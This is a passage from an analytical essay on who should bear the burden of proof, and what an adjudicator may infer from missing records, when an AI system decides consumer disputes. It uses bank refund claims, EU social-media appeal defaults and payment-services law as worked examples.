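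So a deployer that writes "decide on the balance of probabilities" into its instructions has chosen a standard and left the production burden open.

### How sure the adjudicator should be

In the Hay and Spier model, the evidence is decisive whenever someone files it, so nobody has to decide under doubt. Real logs are often ambiguous, such as one showing that the right code came from a phone enrolled two days earlier. The adjudicator then needs a standard of proof, which it can derive from the harm each kind of mistake does.

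Suppose that after seeing everything, the adjudicator puts the probability that the claim is true at *p*. A refund is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*) × (harm of a wrong refund). The expected harm of a refusal is *p* × (harm of a wrong refusal). The refund does less expected harm when

*p* > (harm of a wrong refund) / (harm of a wrong refund + harm of a wrong refusal).

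If each mistake does €400 of harm, the threshold is 400/800, or 50%, which is the ordinary civil standard. If a wrong refusal does €1,200 of harm because the customer misses her rent, the threshold falls to 400/1,600, or 25%. If a wrong refund does €1,200 of harm because other customers learn that false claims succeed, the threshold rises to 1,200/1,600, or 75%. The calculation can leave out the €900 itself because one side gains what the other loses. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, which helps because nobody will be able to put exact figures on them.

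Somebody still has to judge that ratio, and a bank that judges it alone will probably find wrong refunds very harmful. Hay gives one reason to treat some wrong refusals as more harmful. A party who alleges fraud usually has to prove it, and he suggests this may be because the accused can lose a reputation worth far more than the sum in dispute. When a bank refuses a refund by calling its customer a liar, she stands to lose well over €900.

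At *p* = 0.3 and a threshold of 50%, an empty file leads to a refusal, even though under the comparison of costs the bank had to produce the evidence. The two results are compatible because the 30% was estimated before anyone knew whether the bank would file its log. If the bank had to file it and didn't, the adjudicator should change the estimate to reflect that failure.

### The burden as a screen against weak claims

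Hay and Spier's formula takes the claims as given, but the burden also affects who files a claim. Hay's own paper begins with an argument that claimants should almost never carry the burden. Someone who knows her claim is false and expects a decision based on the evidence gains nothing by filing. The claims that are filed are therefore true, and making claimants prove them is wasteful. If the respondent carries the burden instead, nobody has to produce evidence.

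The argument fails if claimants are unsure of the facts or if respondents pay to settle. A customer may have forgotten a subscription, or she may know her claim is false and hope the bank will pay her to drop it. Hay's analysis of settlement shows that a respondent will pay no more to end a false claim than it would cost to disprove it. For the bank this is €5, so if the two sides split that amount equally, the false claimant gets €2.50. If the customer bears the burden instead, a true claim is worth only €700 to her after the cost of proof, so it settles for between €700 and €900. At the midpoint, she gives up €100 of the €900 she is owed.

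Sanchirico (1996), in *The Burden of Proof in Civil Litigation*, gives a different reason for placing the burden on the claimant. Hearings use public money, and a court can't tell which cases justify the expense until it has heard them. Claimants know more about their own cases, so if the court announces that it will award nothing unless the evidence leaves it reasonably certain, those with weak claims will not sue.

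Suppose a builder claims for delay, the hearing costs €6,000, and the court's best estimate afterwards is that the owner owes €10,000. If the court is sure that the true figure lies between €8,000 and €12,000, with every amount in that range equally likely, awarding €10,000 leaves an average error of €1,000. Awarding nothing would leave an average error of €10,000, so the hearing has removed €9,000 of error for €6,000, and in Sanchirico's scheme the builder receives €10,000. If the true figure could instead be anywhere from zero to €20,000, again with every amount equally likely, the average error after an award is €5,000. The hearing has then removed only €5,000 of error, less than it cost, so the builder receives nothing, although the best estimate is the same.

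The court has to commit to this in advance, because once it has heard the second case, the €6,000 has been spent and the most accurate decision is to award €10,000 anyway. If builders expect the court to do that, the screen stops working.

The screen depends on claimants predicting how certain the court will be. In a dispute over records, the court's certainty depends partly on what the other side produces. If the site owner withholds its access log, the range of possible figures stays wide, and the builder's claim fails because of uncertainty the owner caused. The argument for a screen also weakens as hearings become cheaper. If an AI adjudicator could hear the second builder's claim for €60 instead of €6,000, it would easily be worth hearing.

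### Incentives to behave well

People also behave differently before a dispute if they know who will have to prove what. Hay and Spier found no such effect under their assumptions, because careless defendants always lose and careful ones always win, whoever has the burden of proof. They didn't claim this holds in practice.

Gómez (2001) shows in *Burden of Proof and Strict Liability* that it can fail even in their model. He changes one detail, so that a careless defendant pays only for the extra harm the carelessness caused. Suppose an additional security check costs a bank €0.85 per payment and cuts the chance of a €900 theft from 0.2% to 0.1%. The check prevents €0.90 of expected loss, so the bank should run it. If customers have to prove that the bank skipped the check, the bank compares €0.85 with €0.90 and runs the check.

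If the bank has to prove that it ran the check, it also pays for proof after every theft that the check fails to prevent. If each proof costs €200, this adds €0.20 per payment and raises the cost of care to €1.05, so the bank does better by skipping the check and paying for the thefts. If each proof costs €5, it adds half a cent, and the bank still runs the check. Gómez's objection is therefore serious where proof is expensive, but has little force against a party that can retrieve a log cheaply.

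Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, finds more generally that when a dispute is about how one party behaved, placing the burden of proof on the other party gives the first the strongest incentive to behave well. He notes that the law usually does this. An injured person must prove the defendant's negligence, and the defendant must prove that the injured person was careless too. Gómez's example suggests part of the reason, which is that making people prove their own good conduct makes behaving well less attractive.

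If the dispute is about the customer's conduct, such as whether she approved the payment or gave her code to a stranger, the incentive and cost arguments both put the burden on the bank. If it is about whether the bank's security was adequate, the incentive argument puts the burden on the customer, while the cost argument still puts it on the bank. With a €5 log, the cost argument looks stronger because the loss of incentive is so small.

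Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, drop the assumption that both sides have access to the same evidence. In their model, both have a first file, but each has only some chance of having the second. If the aim is to give a potential wrongdoer the strongest reason to take care, the burden should tend to fall on the party more likely to have the second file.

They work through an example in which the first file, taken at face value, slightly suggests that the defendant was careful, because it is 0.9 times as likely after carelessness as after care. If the defendant has the second file 80% of the time and the claimant has it 60% of the time, the ratio rises to about 1.15 once the court allows for what each side would choose to hide. The defendant should then lose unless he produces more evidence. If the percentages are swapped, the ratio falls to 0.65 and the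 claimant should lose, even though the court has seen the same documents.

Demougin and Fluet also find that a court can settle into a bad rule that seems to confirm itself. If defendants expect to lose on an incomplete file, those with good evidence produce it, so a silent defendant probably has none. If they expect to win, even those with good evidence stay silent, and the court correctly observes that silence means little. Both patterns can be stable, but only the first gives the right incentives. If an AI adjudicator is trained on decisions made under a rule that gave banks no reason to file their logs, its training data will contain equally thin files for honest and dishonest refusals, and it may learn that a missing log is unimportant.

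As a remedy, they propose that a higher authority set the burden in advance, or that the judge announce during the case who will win if nobody files anything more. German judges already give such notices. *Preponderance of Evidence*, a paper on the same problem, adds that if litigation costs are ignored, the best burden follows from the principle behind the standard of proof. This qualifies Hay and Spier's point about independence. The standard alone doesn't determine the burden, but someone who has chosen deterrence as the aim can derive both the standard and the burden from that aim.

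Deterrence also limits the use of statistics about other people. Demougin and Fluet discuss an old puzzle in which 600 of the 1,000 people at a concert got in without paying and every ticket stub is lost. Each person is 60% likely to be a gatecrasher, but Demougin and Fluet would have the court ignore that figure and start from even odds. If the 60% were enough to hold someone liable, buying a ticket would not protect anyone from liability. The same objection applies to refusing the customer because 70% of such claims are false, since an honest customer could do nothing to avoid being refused. Hay and Spier do use such percentages, but only to decide who should produce evidence, which is much easier to defend than using them to decide who wins.

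### Whether anyone keeps the records

All of these models assume that the evidence already exists. But a bank decides how long to keep detailed logs, and the burden of proof affects how valuable those logs are to the bank.

Suppose one payment in 10,000 leads to a dispute, and the log would show that the bank was right in 70% of those disputes. If the bank loses whenever it has no log, keeping the log saves it 0.7 × (€900 − €5), or about €627 per dispute. That is roughly six cents per payment, probably far more than it costs to store the log. If the customer has the burden of proof, the bank wins without a log, so keeping one can only help customers whose claims it supports. A bank that cares only about these disputes would delete the log. It may keep logs for other reasons, such as catching thieves, but those logs may not contain the evidence a customer needs.

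This is a strong argument for putting the burden on the record holder, and it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. In *Liability Under Uncertainty*, Porat (1999) goes further and proposes making people liable for negligently damaging evidence that others need.

The incentive can also be too strong. Parchomovsky and Stein (2010), in *The Distortionary Effect of Evidence on Primary Behavior*, argue that people often act wastefully because doing so will help them in court. A bank afraid of losing every poorly documented dispute might demand a fingerprint and a selfie for a €3 coffee. They accept that better records also make decisions cheaper and more accurate, and that these benefits sometimes outweigh the waste. In the coffee example, the remedy is probably to limit what the bank must record but keep the burden on the bank.

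### When the customer can't reach the evidence at any price

The assumption that matters most for the bank customer is that both sides can get the evidence for less than the amount at stake. If she can't get the log at all, applying the formula mechanically gives a badly wrong answer. It favours putting the burden on her, because she then has nothing to file and spending on proof is zero, compared with €3.50 per dispute when the bank carries the burden. Over 100 disputes, this saves €350 on proof, but the 30 customers with true claims lose €900 each, or €27,000 in total.

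The same thing happens when the log is available but costs too much. Under Hay's version of the model, a party files evidence only if the chance of winning times the stake exceeds the cost. With €900 at stake and a cost of €200, the customer must believe her chance of winning is above 22%. If the payment is €150, she gives up even if she is certain she would win. The bank's cost is €5, so it needs a chance of only about 0.6% on the larger payment and about 3% on the smaller one. The burden has the most influence on who wins in small disputes, which are also the ones organisations are most likely to automate.

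Hay and Spier also assume that the court sees either all the evidence or none, reasoning that if one side files a misleading selection, the other will supply the rest. A customer who doesn't have the log can't do that, so the bank can file the line showing the right code and leave out the one showing a phone enrolled two days earlier. The rule therefore has to specify which records the bank must file, rather than just requiring it to "produce evidence."

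### When AI makes claims nearly free

Hay's model already assumes that filing costs almost nothing. If the respondent has the burden of proof, claimants then stand to gain by filing any claim with some chance of success. People mostly haven't done this, because writing a complaint takes an evening and most people don't like lying. Software that drafts and sends complaints saves them that time.

Suppose a bank gets 1,000 claims, of which 300 are true, and automated senders add 20,000 false ones. The share of true claims drops from 30% to 1.4%, which is below the 2.4% at which it becomes cheaper overall for customers to carry the burden of proof. If the bank carries it, the bank must file 20,700 logs, one for each false claim, at a cost of €103,500. If customers carry it, the 300 honest ones spend €60,000 in total, and the senders have no reason to file because they can prove nothing. Senders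 do have a reason to file when the bank carries the burden, because it may sometimes fail to answer. If it can't find the log in one case out of 100, each false claim brings in €9 on average.

The flood of complaints is a valid objection to putting the burden on the record holder, but automation also cuts the cost of answering. If the bank retrieves and files each log automatically for €0.50, the 20,700 answers cost €10,350, and the bank is again the party that can produce the evidence more cheaply. It would also lose fewer cases by failing to reply. Requiring an initial showing from complainants could keep out many false claims before the bank has to answer, as long as software can't produce the showing as easily as it writes complaints. A signed statement used to meet that condition because it took some effort and the signer risked punishment for lying. Software has now removed the effort,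 and the risk of punishment doesn't deter people the bank can't identify.

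## What can be concluded when the record holder produces nothing?

Suppose the bank has to file its log on the €900 payment, the deadline passes, and no log arrives. The bank may be hiding a log that supports the customer, but it may also have deleted the log months ago, or the request may have gone to an inbox nobody reads. If the adjudicator ignores the missing log, the bank has a reason to file nothing whenever the log would hurt its case. But if the adjudicator always counts a missing log against the bank, it will sometimes refund customers who made the payment themselves.

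### Adverse inference and destroyed evidence

An adverse inference is the conclusion that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. The classic English example is *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722). A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn its value. The goldsmith's apprentice took out the stones and gave back the empty setting. The boy could prove that the shop had kept the stones, but not how good they were. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them and showed otherwise.

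Later courts limited this inference. In *Wisniewski v. Central Manchester Health Authority* (1998), a case about a doctor who did not testify, the English Court of Appeal held that the party seeking the inference must first offer some evidence on the point, however weak. A good reason for the silence removes the inference, and a partly convincing one weakens it. Under that approach, the bank customer needs at least her own statement, and the bank can explain why it produced nothing.

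Lawyers call the destruction of evidence spoliation. In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic records that a party should have kept for a lawsuit, lost through a lack of reasonable care, and cannot replace. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order what is needed to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the missing records. The court may presume that the records were unfavourable, or decide the whole case against the party that lost them, only if that party intended to deprive the other side of them. The committee that drafted the 2015 version of the rule reasoned that a careless party could just as easily lose records that would have helped it.

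The rule applies only once a party should expect a lawsuit, so a bank that deletes every log after 90 days, before the customer has noticed the payment, would normally not violate it.

### Why a party with good evidence should show it

The economic case for adverse inference comes from two papers on what sellers tell buyers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In both, everyone knows that one party has proof, which it can withhold but not forge. That party will reveal the proof unless it is unfavourable, so the other side can treat silence as bad news.

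Suppose there are five equally common kinds of log, and an adjudicator who read one would put the probability that the customer authorised the payment at 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% or 10%, depending on the kind. The higher the probability, the larger the share of the money the bank keeps. If no bank filed its log, the adjudicator would assume the average, 50%, so banks with a 90% or 70% log do better by filing. A bank that stays silent must then have one of the other three logs, which average 30%, so banks with a 50% log file too. The remaining two average 20%, so banks with a 30% log also file. Only banks with a 10% log stay silent, so the adjudicator can infer that a silent bank has one.

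A refund is usually all or nothing, so the bank files any log that would win the case and withholds the rest.

All this depends on the adjudicator holding silence against the bank. Demougin and Fluet found that even a party with good evidence stays silent if it expects to win anyway.

### The €900 payment in numbers

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which the bank's silence should change the probability that a claim is true. It compares how often the bank would be silent if the claim were true with how often it would be if the claim were false.

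Assume again that 30% of such claims are true, so the probability that the payment was unauthorised starts at 0.3. Suppose the bank stays silent in 80% of unauthorised cases, where its log would usually hurt it, and in 5% of authorised cases, where somebody forgets to answer. After silence, the probability that the payment was unauthorised is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.24 / 0.275 ≈ 0.87.

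The customer started with a claim that was probably false and now clearly wins.

Now suppose the bank loses half its logs through routine deletion and system failures, regardless of what they contain. It then produces nothing in 90% of unauthorised cases (the lost half, plus 80% of the other half) and in 52.5% of authorised ones. The probability that the transaction was unauthorised rises only to 0.27 / 0.6375, or about 0.42, so she loses at the ordinary threshold of 50%.

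| Out of 1,000 disputes | Unauthorised | Authorised | Share unauthorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| All disputes | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Bank silent, no logs lost | 240 | 35 | 87% |
| Bank silent, half of logs lost | 270 | 368 | 42% |

The strength of the inference depends mostly on how often a bank produces no log when the log would have won it the case. With these figures, the decision changes once the bank loses about 34% of its logs. How often a bank at fault produces nothing matters much less. Even if the bank withheld every surviving log that hurt it, the 42% would rise only to 45%.

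An adjudicator can often improve on the 42% estimate by asking whether the log still exists. Of the 638 silent cases in the last row, about 500 involve a lost log, and 30% of those payments were unauthorised, the same share as before anyone asked for the log. In the other 138, the bank is withholding the log, and 87% of those payments were unauthorised. Asking only helps if the bank can't lie, so the adjudicator should request a deletion record or the bank's retention schedule.

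### Other innocent reasons for silence

The cost of retrieving a record can have the same effect as losing it. If restoring an archived log costs €200 and the payment was €150, the bank will file nothing, whatever the log shows. Silence is then equally likely in authorised and unauthorised cases, and the probability stays at 30%. If the bank can retrieve the log for €5, cost doesn't explain its silence.

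Privacy law can also bar disclosure. A log may contain another person's location, or a platform's file may contain private messages from someone outside the dispute. If the law forbids disclosure in every such case, failure to produce the record again proves nothing. But the prohibition often covers only part of a record, so the record holder can redact that part or let the adjudicator inspect the record under restrictions.

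Finally, the record holder may ignore the forum. The disclosure argument applies only to a party that wants to win. If the bank can disregard the decision, or if answering would cost it more than losing, it has no reason to file even a perfect log.

### Silence as evidence and silence as an offence

When a bank produces no evidence, an adjudicator can infer that the customer's account is more probable and rule against the bank on that basis. It can also rule against the bank as a sanction, so that banks file their logs in future. A sanction can be justified even where the inference fails. The EU's presumption that a product is defective when its manufacturer withholds evidence is partly a sanction.

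An inference and a sanction can lead to opposite decisions in the same case. When the bank loses half its logs, the inference gives only 42%, so the system refuses the refund. Under a sanction, the system grants the refund because the bank should have kept the logs.

Suppose the decision is always right when the bank files a log, so all errors come from cases where it files none. In 1,000 disputes, refusing every refund in those cases produces 270 wrong refusals, while granting every refund as a sanction produces 368 wrong refunds. The sanction therefore makes decisions less accurate if the bank goes on losing logs at the same rate. If the threat of losing €900 each time persuades the bank to keep all its logs, wrong refunds fall to 35. The sanction produces fewer errors than refusing every refund once the bank loses less than about 35% of its logs.

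The adjudicator therefore needs different facts to impose a sanction than to draw an inference. For a sanction, it has to know whether the bank could have kept and filed the log, and whether losing the case would make the bank do so next time. Punishing the bank achieves little if the log burned in a data centre fire, and is worse if the bank was obeying privacy law.

### Appeals Centre Europe

Social media disputes in the EU provide figures on record holders that produce nothing. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets a user challenge a removed post, a suspended account or a platform's refusal to remove a reported post before a certified body outside the courts, such as Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin. RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body* reports that the centre began with a grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board and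 is now funded by fees that platforms pay for each case. Its expert team reviews the content before deciding, but an AI adjudicator could use the same rule for missing evidence.

According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*, the centre asks the platform for the content in dispute and may issue a "default decision" in the user's favour if the platform doesn't send it within 30 days. When the complaint is about a post that is still online, the centre can instead follow the user's link and review the post without the platform's help.

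In those twelve months the centre made 7,378 default decisions for users, or 72% of the total. After reviewing the content in the remaining cases, it overturned the platform's decision 1,714 times and upheld it 1,193 times. Platforms therefore lost 59% of the reviewed cases, and 88% of all cases once the defaults are included.

Most of the defaults concerned suspended accounts. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but platforms sent the relevant content in fewer than 150 of them, and the centre overturned only about 35% of those suspensions. The centre asks for the last piece of content that supposedly broke the rules, but platforms often reply that they can't find it, even when the user has supplied all the details the platforms agreed were necessary. Some send the text of the user's profile instead, which is little use, and some argue that suspensions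 for repeated violations fall outside the law.

### How many of the defaults were right?

If the reviewed cases were representative, they would show how often a full review would have matched the default. Applying the overall 59% would make about 4,350 of the 7,378 defaults correct. But the 59% comes mostly from disputes about posts, while most of the defaults involve suspensions, so estimating each type separately is better. The centre gives approximate numbers of defaults for removed posts and for posts left online. Subtracting those from the total leaves roughly 5,000 defaults on suspensions.

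| Type of dispute | Defaults for the user, roughly | Overturned after review | Defaults that a review would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | 5,000 | 35% | 1,750 |
| Removed post | 1,200 | 52% | 620 |
| Post left online | 1,100 | 63% | 690 |
| Total | 7,300 | | 3,060, or 42% |

On this estimate, more than half of the defaults favoured users who would have lost a review. For suspensions alone, a default in the platform's favour would have been right 65% of the time. The centre calls its defaults procedural, and they make more sense as sanctions than as findings about what the user did.

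However, the reviewed suspensions may not be representative. They make up less than 3% of the eligible ones, so the true figure for the rest could be almost anything. The mix of platforms also differs. TikTok accounts for 56 of the 132 reviewed suspensions in the centre's chart, while Facebook and Instagram account for more than 4,600 of the eligible disputes. This difference matters because the overturn rate in the chart ranges from 25% to 45% across platforms.

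If platforms send content mainly when it supports them, as the disclosure argument predicts, then justified suspensions are overrepresented in the reviewed cases, and the defaults are right more than 35% of the time. Consistent with this, the overturn rate is lowest for suspensions, where platforms disclose least, and highest for posts left online, which the centre can often view without the platform's help. This is weak evidence, because the types of dispute also differ in other ways.

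The missing suspensions may also be a different kind of case. Most of the users had lost their accounts for supposedly breaking rules about accounts, and a ban for running a fake account may not rest on any single post that the platform could send. No one knows whether such bans are more or less accurate than bans for hate speech. Finding out would require a full review of a random sample, including cases the platforms would rather not discuss.

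The newest figures are a further reason not to apply an overturn rate from one group of cases to another. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) reports that platforms lost 74% of reviewed cases between October 2025 and September 2026, up from 59%. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) puts the number of reviewed decisions at nearly 5,000. Scam posts were a growing share of the caseload, but even without them the rate would be about 71%. An accuracy estimate for defaults would be much higher with this year's rate than with last year's, even though nobody had examined any more of the defaulted cases.

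### YouTube's privacy explanation

The YouTube disputes at Appeals Centre Europe show how little can be concluded when a platform produces nothing. According to the centre's *Transparency Report November 2024 to August 2025*, YouTube had sent it nothing by the end of August 2025. The centre had decided only 29 of the 343 eligible disputes about YouTube, and 13 of those decisions were defaults.

A YouTube spokesperson, quoted in a story that Columbia Gorge News carried, answered that the centre "has not put in place the privacy safeguards necessary" for sharing user data. YouTube also pointed to its own appeals system. The privacy objection is reasonable on its face, since the centre was an outside body less than a year old asking for users' data. If privacy was the real reason, YouTube's silence is not evidence of who was right in any particular dispute.

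The other 16 decisions let us check whether YouTube's silence meant that it was wrong. They concerned posts that users had reported as hate speech and that were still online, so the centre could review them through the users' links. It overturned YouTube in eight cases and upheld it in eight, so an adjudicator that had taken YouTube's silence as an admission would have been wrong half the time. Sixteen cases are very few and all of one kind, but YouTube played no part in selecting them, so they are more informative than their number suggests.

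Privacy alone seems a less convincing explanation for what happened later. Appeals Centre Europe reports that it reached a data-sharing agreement with YouTube after October 2025 and received its first content. Yet over the year to September 2026, it asked Google, YouTube's parent company, for more than 850 pieces of content and received two. The two sides also disagree about whether the law covers comments, and YouTube maintains that it does not.

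Even if Google's reasons are bad, its silence is weak evidence that it was wrong, because it almost never answers. Suppose each of 850 requests concerned a separate dispute, Google was wrong in half of them, and both items it sent came from disputes in which it was right. Silence in a dispute would then raise the probability that Google was wrong from 50% to only 50.1%. A ruling against Google would therefore have to be justified as a sanction for not answering.

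### What a default costs the platform

The sanction is also weak because the centre's decisions are not binding. Platforms must engage with the process in good faith but can reject the result. Paddy Leerssen, who studies the Digital Services Act at the University of Amsterdam, told Tech Policy Press (2025) that the decisions are advisory. A user can therefore win by default and still be locked out of the account. The centre says it hears every week from frustrated users who feel the process has fallen short.

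Suppose a platform is sure it suspended an account correctly. Finding and sending the post costs €5, and restoring the account would cost €20 in extra moderation. If the platform has to obey the decision, sending the post saves it €20. If only one adverse decision in ten takes effect, sending the post saves €2 on average, so the platform does better by staying silent. It breaks even when one in four takes effect. If the platform can choose which decisions to follow, it can ignore this one, and sending the post saves it nothing.

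The original design had stronger incentives. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, trace the scheme to a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec. In the experiment, decisions were binding and complainants paid a significant fee. Only if the complaint succeeded did the platform have to reimburse that fee and pay the dispute body. The platform's own decisions became more accurate under these rules. In the version that became law, decisions aren't binding, and in practice users pay nothing while platforms pay whether they win or lose.

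Sullivan and colleagues mainly blame the fees, and argue that the present structure rewards quantity over quality. They write from experience with an industry partnership whose members include the platforms that pay those fees, but their description of the incentives is hard to dispute. Under the experiment's rules, a platform that lost a complaint had to pay the fees and comply, whereas today it pays the same fee whether it wins or loses.

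### Do platforms follow the decisions?

By the end of August 2025, Meta had implemented around 100 of the centre's decisions against it, about half of those where it told the centre what it had done. TikTok had replied in 20 cases and implemented the decision in 10. These shares leave out every case in which the platform didn't reply, so they probably overstate how often the two companies comply.

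The results in the next report are worse. Three civil society groups had filed many complaints about hate speech that platforms left online. The centre sent the platforms more than 1,000 decisions on those cases but knew of only a handful that any platform had implemented.

User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, has more systematic data. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that TikTok's final handling of the content matched the body's conclusion in nearly 90% of cases, against about 13% for Meta's platforms. Staff of User Rights co-wrote the article with a company that sells moderation software, so both have an interest in the system's success. The 90% also overstates how often TikTok deferred to User Rights, because it includes cases in which the two agreed and cases in which TikTok reversed its own decision early. Still, the large gap between the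 companies shows that a platform may follow advisory decisions if it chooses to.

None of these figures separates defaults from decisions made after a review. Platforms may well follow defaults less often, since a default gives them no reason to think they were wrong about the post.

The threat of a default hasn't brought in much evidence either. Defaults made up 52% of the centre's decisions up to August 2025, when it began issuing them in large numbers, and 72% in the year to March 2026. Part of the rise came from the large number of suspension disputes, which the centre accepted only from June 2025. But the centre reported that the share of cases in which it received content had stopped growing. At User Rights, 66% of decisions on restricted content, which the platform should have supplied, were based on missing information, and nearly all of those favoured the complainant.

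The latest year looks only slightly better. By EconoTimes's count, the number of cases in which Appeals Centre Europe reviewed content was about 25% of the number it found eligible, compared with 23% in the earlier report, though the two periods overlap by six months. The centre notes some improvement in what Meta sends on suspensions.

Incentives are only part of the explanation. Eder and colleagues point out that some platforms can't easily trace their own moderation decisions from start to finish, which makes the relevant data hard to find. Meta gives users a reference number that often lets the company locate the content automatically. As of August 2025, TikTok had no such number and searched by hand. A penalty can't make a company produce a file it can't find, but it would give the company a reason to build a better filing system. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute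 settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an external study from November 2026, identifies five problem areas, including fees, the exchange of case information and the implementation of decisions. It concludes that the system depends partly on good-faith cooperation.

EU legislators dropped binding decisions partly because critics feared a privatised court system. Making the defaults binding would give platforms a much stronger reason to answer, but it would also create a serious risk of restoring accounts that were rightly suspended. If platforms had stayed silent anyway, they would have had to restore roughly 5,000 accounts. On the 35% estimate, about 3,250 of those had been rightly suspended, including some that belonged to scammers. Platforms would presumably search harder for evidence if silence had that result, especially about the accounts they most wanted to keep out, but nobody has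 tested how much harder.

A penalty doesn't have to decide the dispute, though. Platforms already owe a fee for each case. If that fee were €10 higher for a default than for a reviewed decision, the platform in the example would spend €5 to find and send the post, and no account would have to be returned to a scammer.

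## How do payment rules divide the burden between customer and bank?

In the United States, the EU and the UK, when a customer denies making a payment, the bank must prove its case if it refuses a refund. These rules long predate AI adjudicators and are more detailed than those for most consumer disputes. They protect customers much better against payments someone else made from their accounts than against payments a fraudster tricked them into making.

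### The American rule

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Its official text on govinfo puts the burden of proof on the bank in any lawsuit over a consumer's liability for an unauthorised transfer. The bank must show that the consumer authorised the transfer or, failing that, that she meets the conditions for bearing part of the loss.

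Those conditions mostly concern how quickly she reported the problem. A customer who tells the bank within two business days of learning that her card is gone loses at most $50. If she waits longer, her share can rise to $500, but only for losses that the bank proves a prompt report would have prevented. If she doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the statement that showed it, the $500 limit no longer covers later thefts that a timely report would have prevented. Carelessness with the card doesn't raise her share. Under the official commentary on the rules, even a customer who writes her PIN on her debit card keeps the same limits.

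The Act treats whether a payment happened and whether the customer consented to it as separate questions. Under its rule on documents, a statement showing a transfer to another person is prima facie proof that the transfer took place, which means it stands unless the other side rebuts it. The statement doesn't establish who ordered the transfer.

The customer can get an answer without suing. An unauthorised transfer counts as an "error" under the complaints provision on govinfo, so the bank must investigate it, normally within ten business days, or 45 days if it returns the money provisionally. If the bank finds no error, it must explain why and, at her request, send copies of the documents it relied on. A bank that had no reasonable basis for refusing her claim may owe her three times her damages.

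These duties resemble the protections Justice O'Connor relied on in *Schaffer*, but they are weaker in that the bank has to send only the documents it relied on and can leave out the ones that hurt its case.

### Authentication and consent in European law

When a customer denies a payment, the bank must prove that the payment passed the required check (authentication), that the bank recorded it accurately, and that no technical fault affected it. In the EU, this rule is in Article 72 of the second Payment Services Directive (2015), usually called PSD2. The UK has nearly the same rule in regulation 75 of its Payment Services Regulations 2017.

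A thief with the right code also passes the check, so under the article the recorded use of a card or app is not necessarily enough by itself to prove that the customer authorised the payment, committed fraud or was grossly negligent. A bank that alleges fraud or gross negligence must provide supporting evidence.

The drafting leaves a gap because the bank must prove authentication, but the dispute is about consent. A bank could file a log showing no errors and claim it has met its burden of proof. The customer's best reply is the sentence about recorded use, though the word "necessarily" lets a court find that the log is enough in a particular case.

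Germany's Federal Court of Justice relied on that word in a 2016 online banking case. It accepted that a bank can use its records as prima facie proof that the customer consented to a payment, but only if the bank first proves that its security system was practically impossible to defeat at the time and worked properly for that payment. The customer can then undermine that proof with facts that suggest misuse, and doesn't have to explain how a thief got in. The court did not let banks use this kind of proof to show that a customer was grossly negligent.

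### Refund first, argue later

A Polish woman was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to confirm the sale. The link led to a copy of her bank's website, where she entered her login details. The thief used them to transfer about €700 out of her account. She told the bank the next day, but it refused to refund her because it considered her grossly negligent.

The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on 15 October 2026 that the bank had to refund the customer first, by the end of the next business day (*Payment services*, 2026). The only exception under PSD2 is when the bank reasonably suspects the customer herself of fraud, and it must report that suspicion to the national authority. The bank may later reclaim the money if it proves that the customer was grossly negligent. If the bank did not have to refund first, the Court reasoned, the customer would have to bring proceedings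 herself, at her own cost and inconvenience.

The ruling makes the bank the claimant, so after refunding the €700 it must decide whether the sum is worth suing for. Many Belgian banks had been withholding refunds while they investigated whether customers had been grossly negligent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU court says banks must refund phishing victims before proving negligence* (2026).

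A customer must also report an unauthorised payment without undue delay after noticing it, and within 13 months. The Court dealt with late reports in *Veracash* (2025), a French case under the previous directive, which had similar rules. A man disputed daily cash withdrawals over about seven weeks, made with a card he said he never received. The Court held that a customer who knows of an unauthorised payment and delays reporting it can lose the refund even within the 13 months. But if the payment was made with a lost, stolen or misappropriated card, the customer loses the refund only if the delay was deliberate or grossly negligent, and only for the payments affected by that delay.

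An AI adjudicator can't refuse a refund just because the customer reported the payment 60 days after it was made. It needs evidence of when she learned of the payment and why she waited. If the file has no such evidence, the adjudicator should treat the report as timely, because the bank has to prove gross negligence. The bank also probably has the best evidence, such as a record of when she opened the statement in its app.

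### The new Payment Services Regulation

The EU is about to replace these rules with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The Council of the EU announced a provisional agreement with the European Parliament on 27 November 2025 (*Payment services*, 2025). The Council formally adopted its position on 29 October 2026, by 27 votes to none, according to the voting results examined in Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). A Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December (Jornal Económico, *Comissão do PE aprova reembolso da banca por burlas*, 2026), and the final vote is scheduled for 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026).

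The Regulation is not yet law. PwC Legal (2026) expects most of it to apply 21 months after it enters into force, and the compulsory check of a payee's name to apply 27 months after. If it enters into force in January 2027, most of it will apply from October 2028, and PSD2 will govern disputes until then.

The text that the Council of the EU circulated in April 2026 closes the gap in Article 72. Its Article 55 requires the bank to prove that the customer *authorised* the payment. Even strong customer authentication, which combines two separate checks such as a phone and a fingerprint, isn't necessarily enough on its own to prove this.

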